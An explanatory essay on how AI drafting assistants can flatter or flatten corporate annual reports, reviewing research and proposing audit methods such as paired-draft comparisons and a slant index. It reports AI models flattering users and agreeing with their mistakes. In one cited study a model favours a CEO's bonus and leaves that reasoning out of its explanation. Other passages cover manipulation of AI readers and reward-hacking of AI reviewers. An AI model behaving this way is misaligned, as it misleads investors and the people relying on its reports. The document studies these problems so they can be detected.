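Most people who contribute to a company's report can't publish their objections separately the way METR did. Whether their doubts appear in the final report depends on the drafting tool, the instructions people give it, and what the company wants readers to believe.

### Four routes to the same sentence

Suppose "The Rotterdam plant should open in September, though one pump is still failing its tests" in a draft becomes "The Rotterdam plant will open in September" in the published report. Any of four causes could explain the change, and each calls for a different remedy.

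| Cause | How the draft changes | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The model's general style | The model tends to write firm, positive sentences, whoever is using it | A different model, or different training |
| Sycophancy | The user seems proud of the project, and the model goes along with that | Prompts that don't reveal what the user hopes to hear |
| Instructions | A manager asks for wording consistent with last year's report, when no pump was failing | A more precise instruction |
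| Deliberate concealment | An executive knows about the pump and removes the clause | Investigation and penalties |

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them when independent judgement would serve them better. Sycophantic polishing is editing that shifts a text towards what whoever commissioned it wants readers to believe. All four causes can produce the same sentence, so readers can't tell from the published report which one was responsible.

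An AI model's general writing style can make text both more flattering and more uniform. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,501 people in Britain wrote paragraphs on political questions. Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek then wrote a version of each from the person's rating, bullet points or full paragraph. Readers who did not know which versions were AI-written thought the AI versions came from more confident and more optimistic people. On a 100-point scale, writers who had seemed unsure gained about 18 points of apparent confidence, while those who had already seemed confident gained fewer than three. All three models changed readers' impressions in much the same way.

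Flattery of the user could explain why a model writes like this, but there is some evidence that models write favourably more generally. Abdulhai and colleagues found that AI-generated peer reviews at a computing conference gave scores a point higher on average. The reviewers using the models had no obvious wish to please the papers' authors, though reviewers who hand their work to a model may be more lenient anyway.

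Instructions can lead even an unbiased model to remove information. "Make this consistent with last year" could mean using the same definitions and headings, or using the same words. An assistant that matched Baxter's 2009 report to the previous year's wording would have deleted the important word "substantial".

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini that differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that users often don't see. When a simulated user repeatedly challenged the model's answers to factual questions, the version instructed to put accuracy first ended up right 82 percent of the time, the version without special instructions 60 percent, and the version instructed to put agreement first 9 percent. All four scored between 53 and 54 percent on neutral questions, so they had similar knowledge. A system prompt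 about supporting the company's message could therefore affect every paragraph of a report without the plant manager knowing that the prompt exists.

An executive who wants to conceal something can delete a clause by hand, without AI. *More Than Human* found that managers with more reason to mislead used AI less, which is some evidence against treating every flattering AI draft as a cover-up.

### How approval can reward a flattering edit

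Developers often train assistants on human preferences. People compare pairs of responses to the same request, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict which response they will prefer. The developer then adjusts the assistant to produce responses that the reward model scores more highly. If people tend to prefer edits that make their work sound good, the assistant will learn to make such edits more often.

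Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse how training can amplify a mild preference. In the simplest case, where the assistant can write either a flattering version or a plain one, their result reduces to

new odds of flattery = old odds × e^(β × reward gap),

where the reward gap is the flattering version's score minus the plain version's, and β measures how strongly training pushes towards high scores.

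Suppose the assistant writes the flattering version 30 percent of the time before this training, and people choose it over the plain one in 60 percent of comparisons. A reward model fitted by the standard method would score the flattering version higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With β = 1, the share of flattering versions rises to 39 percent. With β = 3, it rises to 59 percent, with the same preferences. If the assistant had never written the flattering version before this training, the share would stay at zero.

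Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or disputed a right one. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. On those questions, choosing the highest-scoring of several responses made the assistant agree with the user's mistake more often, while on the rest it made the assistant more accurate.

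Röttger and colleagues found that pleasing writers can conflict with representing their views faithfully, a problem similar to, though distinct from, agreeing with a user's factual mistakes. They generated several versions of each paragraph and used the one that their own reward models predicted would best preserve the writer's stance. This roughly halved how much AI made people's political views seem more extreme. But writers then preferred the AI's paragraph to their own in 49 percent of cases, down from 59 percent. The more faithful versions also made writers seem less confident and less clear, and writers liked seeming confident and clear. A developer who trained a writing assistant only on writers' preferences would probably end up with a less faithful assistant.

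Still, most sycophancy may arise before preference training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models after each stage of training. By the end of an earlier stage, in which developers trained the models on example requests and answers, each model's sycophancy scores were already at least 92 percent of their level after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

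The two papers are compatible, since preference training can only amplify tendencies a model already has. But Yang and colleagues' results suggest that fixing only the approval data would leave much of the problem unsolved. They also suggest that developers, who choose the example answers, bear more of the responsibility than users who like flattery.

### How sycophantic are current models?

Naveed and Fain's feedback test is the measurement closest to document review. They asked GPT-5.4-mini to comment on arguments, mathematical work and poems, with and without a remark from the user about the text. They used another model to judge which comments were more positive.

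| User's remark about the text | No special instructions | Instructions to put accuracy first |
|---|---|---|
| "I really like" | 94.7% | 65.2% |
| "I wrote" | 79.5% | 64.4% |
| "I did not write" | 45.6% | 48.0% |
| "I really dislike" | 2.2% | 7.1% |

*Share of comparisons, excluding ties, in which the feedback was more positive with the remark than without it.*

An investor relations officer who writes "we really like this section, any concerns?" may therefore hear fewer concerns than one who submits the same section without comment. But the percentages don't show how much more positive the feedback became, so some of the differences may be trivial.

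Naveed and Fain also had 198 people write two emails, one about the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbours, and revise them with feedback from one of the four versions. The quality of the final emails did not differ significantly between versions. In a separate study, 200 people discussed policy questions with the assistants, and those who had the accuracy-first version rated it less respectful and less satisfying than the others. The researchers could not tell whether people disliked the disagreement or the tone. Either way, a company that chooses its drafting tool by asking employees which they enjoy using may end up with a more agreeable one.

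Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, measured flattery by estimating how much praise a person's contribution deserved and counting anything above that as excess. Praise that is reasonable for a five-year-old who solves a simple sum would be excessive for an engineer. They found excessive praise in 12 percent of responses from Claude Sonnet 4.6, 15 percent from GPT-5.4, 29 percent from Qwen3 30B and 32 percent from DeepSeek V4 Flash.

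The type of task made an even bigger difference. Claude praised excessively in 42 percent of responses about moral reasoning, but in only about 1 percent of responses to economics questions with a correct answer. *The Price of Agreement* (2026) similarly found that users' objections reduced models' accuracy only slightly or moderately on financial questions answered from documents. In an annual report, this would put management's interpretation of the year at greater risk than the revenue figure.

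A model may also favour the person it works for even when that person doesn't flatter or pressure it. In *Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, 2026), eight models advised a fictional company on whether to cut research or marketing. Cuts would raise short-term profit but sacrifice later gains. The CEO would receive a $250,000 bonus if profit reached a target, and the forecast was either just above the target or $30,000 below it. Every prompt told the model to be objective.

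The model recommended larger cuts when the forecast was below the target, by 8.1 percentage points when it reported to the CEO and 4.3 points when it reported to an outside auditor. The 3.8-point difference estimates the effect of reporting to the CEO, but the evidence for it is fairly weak (p = 0.065). Comparing the CEO with the auditor and the board combined gave stronger evidence. Three of the eight models showed no significant tilt towards the bonus even when they reported to the CEO, and several were no longer current.

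In one trial by So and Imas, a model wrote in its reasoning that a cut would secure the bonus and that the bonus should not drive the decision, but left both points out of its explanation to the CEO. The study tested business advice, not drafting, but a finance chief who asks an assistant to polish the MD&A may also have a bonus that depends on the results the MD&A describes.

### Writing for AI readers

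Many investors now use AI to read filings, which gives companies a reason to write text that AI tools will rate favourably. The best experiments on how these tools respond to confident wording come from scientific peer review.

Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance?*, had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 conference papers in a confident style and a cautious style, with instructions to preserve the scientific content. Six AI reviewers then scored each version separately. All six gave the confident version the higher score more often, between 1.3 and 7 times as often as the cautious one. Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores would have led to acceptance of only the confident version for 21 percent of the papers, and of only the cautious version for about 3 percent.

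The researchers then added hedges to the confident versions without changing the surrounding text. Scores from all three reviewers (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) fell. Removing words that stress certainty had a smaller effect.

The cautious versions had 13.6 hedges per 1,000 words, compared with 1.5 in the original papers and 0.8 in the confident versions. Only two of the six reviewers scored the confident versions significantly higher than the originals. An author who already uses few hedges would therefore gain little by cutting them.

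A second experiment, *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), tested 4,200 versions of 120 papers and found less consistent effects. Making claims of novelty more cautious lowered the AI reviewers' overall score by 0.35 points on average and by up to 0.73. But combining six changes intended to raise scores produced substantial gains when Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote the papers and gains close to zero when GPT-5.5 did. *LLM-REVal* (2025) found that AI reviewers also tended to give lower scores to papers focused on limitations.

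None of these studies tested company filings. A peer reviewer judges how good a paper is, while an investor may ask an assistant to look for signs of trouble, and a hedge could be one of those signs. But if investors use AI to rank companies by the strength of their outlook, a company that hedges honestly could rank below one that doesn't hedge. Each company would then have a reason to remove its hedges, even if investors as a group would learn more if the hedges stayed.

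In May 2026, Bloomberg Government reported that some companies were drafting filings so that AI models would be more likely to miss or downplay unwelcome information. Its only detailed example is a class taught by Bradford Levy at the University of Chicago, in which students can reorder a disclosure's paragraphs but not rewrite them. They use reordering because some models give less weight to the middle of a long document. Other students then try to undo the resulting bias. The article names no company that has done this, so it is weak evidence of how common the practice is. The exercise shows that a company could mislead an AI model without changing a sentence, and counting hedges or specific details would not reveal it.

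### When companies stay silent

AI readers may also affect how much companies disclose. *Voluntary Disclosure, Misinformation, and AI Information Processing* predicts that managers will withhold more when investors use AI. In its model, human investors sometimes miss a disclosure, while an AI reader never does. But when a company discloses nothing, the AI reader invents a figure, which makes the company's silence less noticeable.

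Suppose a company's value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and human investors miss one disclosure in five. According to the paper's formula, managers facing a human reader stay silent if the value is below about 31. That threshold rises to about 39 if there is an even chance that the reader is an AI, and to 50 if the reader is certain to be one.

The researchers checked the assumption about invented figures by asking GPT-3.5 about the earnings forecasts of 100 companies, 100 times each. For companies that had published a forecast, it wrongly answered 23 percent of the time that there was none. For companies that had not, it made one up 62 percent of the time.

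*Voluntary Disclosure, Misinformation, and AI Information Processing* reports that managers' forecasts fell after ChatGPT's launch at companies whose analysts included people with technical backgrounds. The drop, relative to other companies, was 19.8 percent of the average forecast rate. Analysts' backgrounds are only an indirect measure of AI use, and the paper acknowledges that other explanations are possible. Newer models may also invent fewer forecasts. But if managers withhold more, their drafting assistants will have fewer specific facts to work with, which could make reports more generic even if every edit is faithful.

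### What US law can catch

Several US rules discourage flattering or generic text. The SEC's rule against generic risk factors still allows them at the end of the risk factors section, so an assistant could satisfy part of the rule by moving boilerplate there.

The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 created a "safe harbour" that protects many company forecasts from private lawsuits. One way to qualify is to accompany the forecast with meaningful cautionary statements about the important factors that could prove it wrong. A company that lets an assistant delete the mention of the failing pump may lose some of this protection. But once a warning has worked in court, lawyers have good reason to reuse it, so the safe harbour discourages flattering text but encourages uniform text.

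Companies can also face claims for misleading omissions. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors can't sue under Rule 10b-5(b), a central antifraud provision, over a pure omission, meaning one that doesn't make anything the company said misleading. This applies even if another rule required the company to disclose the missing fact, although the SEC can still enforce that other rule.

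| Internal draft | Published report | Likely position under Rule 10b-5(b) |
|---|---|---|
| "One pump is still failing its tests" | "All the pumps have passed their tests" | A false statement, and the strongest case |
| "The plant should open in September, though one pump is still failing its tests" | "The plant will open in September" | Possibly a half-truth, though the safe harbour may protect the forecast |
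| "We believe the plant is due to open in September" | "The plant is due to open in September" | Probably no case if September is the official date |
| A paragraph about the plant's problems | Nothing about the plant | A pure omission, unless it makes another statement misleading |

A misleading statement or omission must also be material, and deleting one "we believe" will rarely meet that standard. If an assistant deletes a hundred hedges from a report, readers may lose a lot of information even though no single deletion would support a lawsuit.

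Shareholders would also find it hard to prove that a company removed a hedge. A test log can show that a pump failed, but only an earlier draft can show that the hedge was there. Under the 1995 law, courts usually pause the exchange of internal documents until they have decided whether a lawsuit can proceed, so shareholders would need grounds for suing over the missing hedge before they could see the draft that contained it.

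### Human sign-off

The chief executive and chief financial officer certify the annual report only to the best of their knowledge. If an assistant removes the engineers' doubts from the draft before the two executives see it, they can sign in good faith.

Authors are better placed to notice such a change, but they may not correct it. Röttger and colleagues asked writers to edit AI-written paragraphs until the text reflected their own opinions, and the writers changed only 23 percent of the paragraphs, mostly in minor ways. In a follow-up study, warnings that AI could make their views seem more extreme had no reliable effect on how often people edited the text. Executives have more at stake than participants in an online study, and clinicians who had to sign AI-drafted notes changed the hedging in thousands of them. But those clinicians had been present at the consultations, while an executive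 who signs an annual report has not seen most of what it describes.

Chiu points out that reports may now draw on more information than human checkers can master. She recommends training the checkers and regularly testing the AI system to build checklists of its common errors. These checklists could include missing hedges and merged estimates as well as invented facts, but only if the testers compare the output with the original drafts.

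### Supervision and shorter reports

Chiu, who focuses on Britain and the EU, also wants regulators to become more involved. She proposes that companies disclose whether they used generative AI in their reporting, which model they used and how they supervised it. Regulators could then see whether a few models dominate and whether reports are becoming more alike. They could also commission audits or tests of the dominant models, perhaps using synthetic data.

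She also worries that if a company drafts its report with the same model that investors and regulators use to analyse it, all of them may miss the same error. She therefore suggests that financial firms also report which models they use, and that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority sample their analyses and recommendations. She acknowledges that similar reports could be easier to compare, and that differently worded prompts may prevent everyone from reaching the same conclusions.

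The tests she describes look for invented facts and errors that spread from one user to another. A model could pass them and still make every company sound equally confident. To test for lost nuance, regulators could take synthetic drafts from companies in different states of health, have the model edit them, and check whether readers can still tell the companies apart.

In the United States, the SEC is concentrating on the length of disclosures. Bloomberg Government reported in May 2026 that Chairman Paul Atkins was considering cuts to required disclosures on risk factors and executive pay. The agency's chief economist, Joshua White, said disclosures should be "useful and not overwhelming" and that companies bear the cost of verifying what they publish. Levy replied that AI tools make the length of a filing matter less, and that the SEC should pay more attention to managers who try to bias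 what those tools find.

Shorter reports would help readers if companies cut boilerplate, but a length limit doesn't determine what they cut. An assistant that has to halve a risk section might keep the familiar warning about cyberattacks and drop the unusual sentence about a failing pump. If the SEC stopped requiring companies to discuss a subject, investors would also find it harder to tell whether a company that didn't mention it had anything to report.

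No securities regulator appears to require companies to disclose that AI helped draft their reports. The closest rule may be in the EU's AI Act, which requires organisations to label AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. It is unclear how far this covers annual reports, and the Act exempts text that a human has reviewed and for which someone holds editorial responsibility. A company that reviews its report before publication would probably be exempt, even if the reviewers never saw the original draft.

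## How could a loss of information or a flattering slant be detected and measured?

Reviewers and investors who see only the finished report can't tell what an assistant removed from the draft. They can compare the report with the company's earlier filings or other companies' reports. A company that saves its drafts can compare the text before and after editing, which gives much better evidence.

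### Measuring surprise in published filings

Costello, Levy and Nikolaev (2023), in *Uncovering Information*, treat a passage as informative if its words are hard to predict from what the company has already filed. A language model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. The information in a document of n tokens is

I = −[log p(token 1) + log p(token 2 | token 1) + … + log p(token n | all earlier tokens)],

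so unlikely words add more than expected ones.

Suppose a model has learned from a company's earlier filings, which all said its Rotterdam plant would open in June. After the words "The plant will open in", the model might give "June" a probability of 0.9 and "September" a probability of 0.02. With base-2 logarithms, "June" adds 0.15 bits of information and "September" adds 5.6.

Costello and colleagues trained a model from scratch on 35.5 billion tokens of filings from 1996 to 2006, leaving out numerical tables. They made a copy for each of 500 companies and trained it further on that company's filings. They then used each copy to score the company's filings from 2007 to 2023 in order, updating it after each one, so it could not have learned what happened after the filing it was scoring. In total, they scored nearly 278,000 filings.

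One example was Apple's January 2007 filing, which reported record revenue and also mentioned two new products. The sentence about the iPhone and Apple TV scored highest.

Investors reacted more to filings with higher scores. Moving from the lowest-scoring tenth of annual and quarterly reports to the highest was associated with a filing-day price movement larger by 41.5 percent of the sample average and trading volume higher by 98.7 percent. Tone also mattered more when it was new. After Costello and colleagues weighted each word's tone by its information, returns differed by 4.84 percentage points between the most negative and most positive tenths of these reports.

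Their method avoids two problems with comparing a report only with last year's. Deleting old, irrelevant text makes two reports less similar, just as adding news does. A paragraph can also be new to the annual report but repeat a press release from months earlier. When the researchers trained models only on annual and quarterly reports, the highest-scoring filings moved prices about 20 percent less than the lowest-scoring ones.

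A score can't show what a company left out. A report that repeats "June" and omits the failed pumps will score as low as one from a company whose plant is on schedule. Analysts may find more in the exhibits attached to company reports, such as contracts. These contained about 150 percent more high-information text than the main documents, and a company has less freedom to reword a contract it has already signed.

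### Fluent text is more predictable

Perplexity measures how hard a text is to predict. AI editing can lower it without removing any facts, because fluent text is easier to predict. Van Nuenen used an older model, GPT-2, to measure the perplexity of personal stories before and after AI rewriting. It averaged 22.8 for the originals, 21.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro's rewrites, 20.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.6's and 17.7 for GPT-5.4's. GPT-5.4's rewrites were the most predictable but stayed closest to the originals in meaning.

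Researchers need a paraphrase control to separate the effect of rewording from a loss of information. They could take a report that people wrote before ChatGPT, have a model reword it, and check that every fact and hedge is still there. If the old report averages 4.0 bits per token, the faithful paraphrase 3.6, and the company's first AI-assisted report 3.3, rewording alone could explain 0.4 of the 0.7-bit fall. The remaining 0.3 could reflect lost information or a year with less to report. Comparing the company with similar ones that still write their reports without AI would help separate these explanations.

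The control should use the same model as the company. *Can You Detect the Difference?* (2025) found that paraphrases by LLaMA, which writes one token after another, were far more predictable than both the original texts and paraphrases by LLaDA, a diffusion model. Outsiders seldom know which model a company used, so they would have to try several and report the range of results.

Changes in length also mean that neither the average information per token nor the total is a reliable sign of lost information by itself. Costello and colleagues average the information over all the tokens in a filing. If a 100-token passage averages 4 bits per token and an assistant adds 50 tokens of filler at 1 bit each, the average falls to 3 bits, even though the passage still contains every fact. The total rises from 400 to 450 bits, but readers learn nothing useful from the filler.

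A model trained on one company's filings could even make AI drafting look informative at first, because phrases typical of chatbots would be unexpected in the company's first AI-assisted report and raise its score. Once the model had learned those phrases, they would lower the scores of later reports.

### When similarity scores measure length

Outsiders may also want to know whether different companies' reports are becoming more alike. A common method is to compute an embedding for each text and average the similarity of all pairs. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (Liu and Shu, 2026) shows that with some embedding models this average mostly reflects how long the texts are.

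An earlier study by Liu found that conservatives' comments on Reddit became more alike after late 2022, relative to the previous trend. In a re-examination of that study, 20,000 comments had an average similarity of 0.904 when cut to their first 10 words and 0.968 when cut to their first 150. That difference is eight times the change Liu reported, even though the comments' authors and subjects were the same.

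Liu and Shu then replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, which preserved only each month's mix of lengths. This still reproduced 81 percent of the reported difference between conservatives and liberals. The same test fully reproduced an apparent rise in similarity after ChatGPT's launch on two technical Stack Exchange sites, where answers had become longer.

Annual reports doubled in length between 1996 and 2013, and the SEC may now shorten them. These changes in length could easily create a false trend in similarity scores. Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing passages of similar length and repeating the random-replacement test. Controlled experiments seem safer. When Liu and Shu reanalysed a well-known experiment on short stories, the AI-assisted stories were still more alike than the unassisted ones with all three embedding programs they tried.

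Outsiders also have to work out which reports involved AI, and detectors can fail on text from newer models. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) found in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* that detectors trained on a vendor's earlier models could fall from catching over 99 percent of rewritten abstracts to 3.8 percent when the next model arrived.

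### Comparing a draft with its edited version

A company knows which text went through an assistant and may have the versions from before and after. Comparing their contents item by item is more reliable than asking another model whether they mean the same thing. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, wrote programs that broke documents into their parts, then compared and scored them. For a recipe, changing 200 grams of butter to 800 grams lowered the score, but changing 200 grams to 0.2 kilograms did not. General similarity measures, including a GPT-5.4 judge, explained at most 25 percent of the variation in these scores.

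Laban and colleagues had models transform a document and then reverse the change, so that a perfect model would restore the original. One task was to split an accounting ledger by type of expense and merge it again. After 20 such edits, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had lost an average of 25 percent of the content. Earnings statements were among the documents that models handled worse. The errors were few but severe, so a reviewer who checks only a few paragraphs could easily miss them. These tasks are harder than polishing a draft, and newer models may do better.

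In a paired-draft audit, auditors should list the facts in the original draft before they see the edited version. They then match each original sentence with its edited counterpart and score the differences. For example, a draft might read: "Engineering expects the Rotterdam plant to open in September at the earliest, because two pumps failed inspection in May. Finance believes June is still possible. The repair may cost $4 million." The assistant might change this to: "Two pumps failed inspection, and we expect the Rotterdam plant to open once repairs are complete. The repairs will cost $4 million."

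| Score | Draft | Edited version |
|---|---|---|
| Facts kept | 5 (the failed pumps, when they failed, each department's estimate, the cost) | 2 (the failed pumps, the cost) |
| Specific terms | 5 (Rotterdam, September, May, June, $4 million) | 2 (Rotterdam, $4 million) |
| Certainty of the cost | "may" | "will" |
| Attributed disagreement | 2 departments' positions | None |

Researchers have already tried parts of this method on other documents. *Actionable Feedback* (2026) broke simulated edits to hospital notes into the smallest separate changes and picked one at random from each note. Nurse practitioners then judged whether its content agreed with a clinician-written reference. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) measured how much of each speaker's contribution to a European Parliament debate the summary kept and clearly attributed to them. The summaries favoured some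 positions in the speaking order, so an audit of AI summaries should vary the order of departments' comments.

To check whether the wording has become more or less certain, auditors could compare the versions side by side without knowing which is the original, as Belem and colleagues did. Several raters should judge each pair, because people often disagree.

Auditors also need to count sentences that have no counterpart in the edited version. In Chen and Chen's experiment, Llama refused to polish 7.5 percent of the messages in the toxicity test, mostly hostile ones. Counting the refusals as the text that readers received lowered the retained share of the toxicity signal from 42 to 31 percent.

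Some changes can make a disclosure more accurate. The draft's cost estimate may have been out of date, for example, or the assistant may have added a correct figure from the company's records. Auditors therefore have to check changes against the evidence and record additions and corrections as well as omissions.

### What can readers still infer?

A fact can survive an edit but become so vague or hard to find that readers miss it. Auditors could test for this by giving each version to different readers and asking questions whose answers the company knows, such as whether the plant will open after June. Each reader gives a probability, and the auditors calculate its squared difference from the truth, which is 1 if the plant will open after June and 0 if it won't. If the answer is yes, a reader who says 60 percent has an error of 0.16, while one who says 30 percent has an error of 0.49.

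A third group should answer without seeing either version, because readers can get some answers right from general knowledge. The share of the draft's useful information that survives is then

(error with no text − error with edited text) / (error with no text − error with draft).

Suppose the average error over many questions is 0.25 with no text, 0.10 with the draft and 0.16 with the edited text. The draft reduces the error by 0.15 and the edited text reduces it by 0.09, so the edited text keeps 60 percent of the draft's reduction. Auditors should first let some readers practise on other polished reports with the answers provided, because readers may learn to recover part of the loss.

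Auditors could also compare the loss of information with the amount of editing. In Chen and Chen's experiment, changing another 10 percent of tokens reduced the toxicity signal by 9.7 percentage points but the topic signal by less than one point. If company reports show a similar pattern, the most heavily edited passages are a good place to start an audit. Light edits can also lose information, since deleting "may" changes only one token but can make a possibility sound certain.

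### A slant index

An editor can keep most of the facts while making good news sound firmer and bad news sound weaker. The following test for sycophantic polishing is an illustration with invented figures, not an established measure.

Two people who have not seen the edited text classify 100 claims in the draft as favourable to the company and 100 as unfavourable. Other people then judge whether the editor strengthened each claim, softened it or left it about the same. Softening includes deleting the claim. Changing "the repair may be late" to "the repair will be late", for example, strengthens an unfavourable claim.

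| Type of claim | Strengthened | Softened | About the same | Net strengthening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 35 | 5 | 60 | 0.30 |
| Unfavourable | 10 | 30 | 60 | −0.20 |

Net strengthening is the share of claims the editor strengthened minus the share it softened. The slant index is the difference between the two rows:

0.30 − (−0.20) = 0.50.

The index can range from −2 to 2, and a negative score means the editing favoured bad news. An editor that made every claim sound firmer by the same amount would score 0 because it would not favour the company, but it would still distort certainty, so auditors need both measures.

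With 100 claims of each type, the margin of error is about ±0.16, so chance alone would be unlikely to produce this result. The margin would be wider if many of the claims came from the same few documents, because a single instruction or cautious manager could affect every claim in a document.

A positive score can arise without bias towards the company if favourable claims are hedged more often than unfavourable ones in the original draft. Suppose 80 of 100 favourable claims contain hedges, compared with 20 of 100 unfavourable ones. An assistant strengthens 40 percent of hedged claims and softens 20 percent of firm ones, whether the news is good or bad. Net strengthening is 0.28 for favourable claims and −0.08 for unfavourable ones, so the index is 0.36, even though the assistant was only moving all claims towards a middle level of certainty. Calculating the index separately for hedged and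 firm claims would correct this, giving 0 in both groups.

### Changing who commissioned the text

The slant index alone can't show why an assistant favours the company. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) treats an answer as sycophantic if the model would have answered differently had the user expressed a different view, and so compares pairs of prompts that differ only in the user's stance. An auditor could do the same by giving an assistant identical drafts and instructions and changing only the line that identifies who commissioned the text.

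*Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (2025) describes a related test in which models summarised the same court opinions for people in different roles. The facts and reasoning in the summaries varied with the role.

The test should include a version with no commissioner and one with an unrelated commissioner. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) uses a similar design, testing models with no description of the user, with the right description and with someone else's. This separates the effect of having any description from the effect of a particular one. The results of a commissioner-swap test might look like this (again, the figures are invented):

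| Commissioner named in the prompt | Slant index |
|---|---|
| None | 0.30 |
| An unrelated hotel chain | 0.32 |
| The company that wrote the draft | 0.50 |
| An investor betting against that company | 0.05 |

Most of the slant in the company's own version would appear even if the prompt didn't mention the company, so it probably comes from the model's general style or the other instructions. Naming any commissioner adds 0.02, and naming the company adds a further 0.18. Removing the company's name from the prompt might therefore reduce the slant to about 0.30, but removing the rest would require different instructions or a different model.

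Some differences between the versions could be reasonable. *BASIL* (2025) notes that changing a prompt can introduce valid evidence, which may make a different answer rational. An investor and a safety regulator might also need different facts about the same plant. But who commissioned the text is not evidence about whether a pump works, so it shouldn't change how certain the text sounds about the pump. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) similarly counts a shift towards the user's views as sycophancy only if it makes the response less faithful to the evidence, weakens independent reasoning or prevents a needed correction.

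The auditor should also run each version several times and vary the wording of the instructions. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites research in which measured sycophancy changed substantially when the same input was phrased as a question instead of an assertion. Testing with a single prompt could therefore make an assistant look much better or worse than it is in ordinary use.

### When a model judges the edits

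An audit of a whole annual report could involve thousands of claims, so a company will probably want a language model to judge most of them. If the model makes more mistakes on one type of claim than the other, it can create a false slant or hide a real one.

Suppose an editor strengthens 30 percent of favourable claims and 40 percent of unfavourable ones. The judge recognises 90 percent of the strengthened favourable claims but only 60 percent of the strengthened unfavourable ones. It also wrongly marks as strengthened 10 percent of the claims in each group that the editor did not strengthen. It would then mark 34 percent of favourable claims and 30 percent of unfavourable ones as strengthened, so the editor would appear to strengthen favourable claims more often when it actually strengthened them less often.

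This could happen if the editor reworded bad news more heavily than good news. Kaliutau found that AI judges miss more changes in meaning when the surrounding text has also changed.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a standard correction for such errors:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the judge correctly identifies, and specificity is the share of other cases that it correctly rejects. For unfavourable claims, the correction gives (0.30 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.60 + 0.90 − 1), or 40 percent, which is the true share.

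But the auditor has to measure the judge's errors separately for each type of claim. If the auditor used the error rates from favourable claims for both types, the corrected figure for unfavourable claims would be 25 percent. The editor would still appear to favour the company, and the false gap would grow from 4 to 5 percentage points. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this problem when comparing two models' answers to biology questions. Using the same error rates to correct both models' results led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which was more accurate.

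People have to check cases to measure the judge's errors. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, the judge has a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 70 percent, and reports a rate of 30 percent. Even with unlimited machine judgements, a 95 percent confidence interval narrower than 10 percentage points requires about 200 human-checked cases. A slant index combines four rates, for strengthening and softening in each type of claim, so it could require several times as many. For a single report, it may be simpler to have people judge a random sample without using a model.

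### Gaming the measures

Once a measure affects which assistant a company buys, vendors will have a reason to optimise for it. An assistant could score well on specificity by adding irrelevant names and dates, which would also make the text harder to predict. It could reduce its slant index by strengthening trivial bad news, such as a delay in repainting the car park, while softening the news of a failing pump. Chen and Chen warn that their measurements could help someone tune a polisher to hide hostility from moderators.

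Auditors can make the index harder to game by deciding in advance which claims matter most and giving them more weight. They can also keep some test passages secret and replace them regularly. The reader test is harder to satisfy with trivial changes, provided its questions cover important facts and the vendor doesn't know the questions beforehand. It would still miss any important fact the questions leave out.

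### The cost and risk of keeping drafts

Storing drafts costs little compared with paying people to assess them. If two people each spend three minutes on each of 200 claims, the judgements take 20 hours in total, not counting the time needed to list the facts and resolve disagreements. A company could limit the cost by auditing a random sample of passages each year and doing a full audit when it changes its model or standard instructions.

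Saved drafts can also become evidence. If a shareholder lawsuit gets past its early stages, the shareholders can usually demand relevant drafts, including any containing a warning that the assistant later deleted. The same drafts could help a company show that it considered a risk honestly and corrected an error. Companies generally have to preserve relevant documents once they expect a lawsuit, so deleting drafts at that point is risky.

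A company should agree with its lawyers in advance which versions of a disclosure to keep and for how long. It should also run the audit before publication, when it can still restore a missing warning. Finding a serious omission after publication creates a record of the problem and may oblige the company to issue a correction.

Keeping only the draft given to the assistant and the draft it returns would show what the assistant changed. It would also be less likely to discourage employees from raising doubts in writing than keeping every comment.

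### Checks for drafters and auditors

| Who | What to do | What it could catch |
|---|---|---|
| Drafter, before editing | Save the draft and mark the facts, hedges and disagreements that must stay | Omissions that nobody remembers later |
| Drafter, when writing the prompt | Ask for specific corrections instead of a "more professional" version, and leave out what the company hopes to say | Unnecessary rewriting and sycophancy |
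| Drafter, after editing | Review tracked changes, especially to numbers, dates and words such as "may", "believe" and "most" | Small changes in fluent text |
| Contributor | Confirm the final wording of any passage based on their work | Merged estimates and missing objections |
| Auditor, before publication | Compare drafts for a random sample of passages and for the most heavily edited ones | Rare but serious errors |
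| Auditor, when the model or instructions change | Calculate the slant index and repeat it with different commissioners | Editing that favours the company |
| Outside analyst | Compare the report with all the company's filings since the last one, and ask about details that have disappeared | Omissions that are visible from outside |

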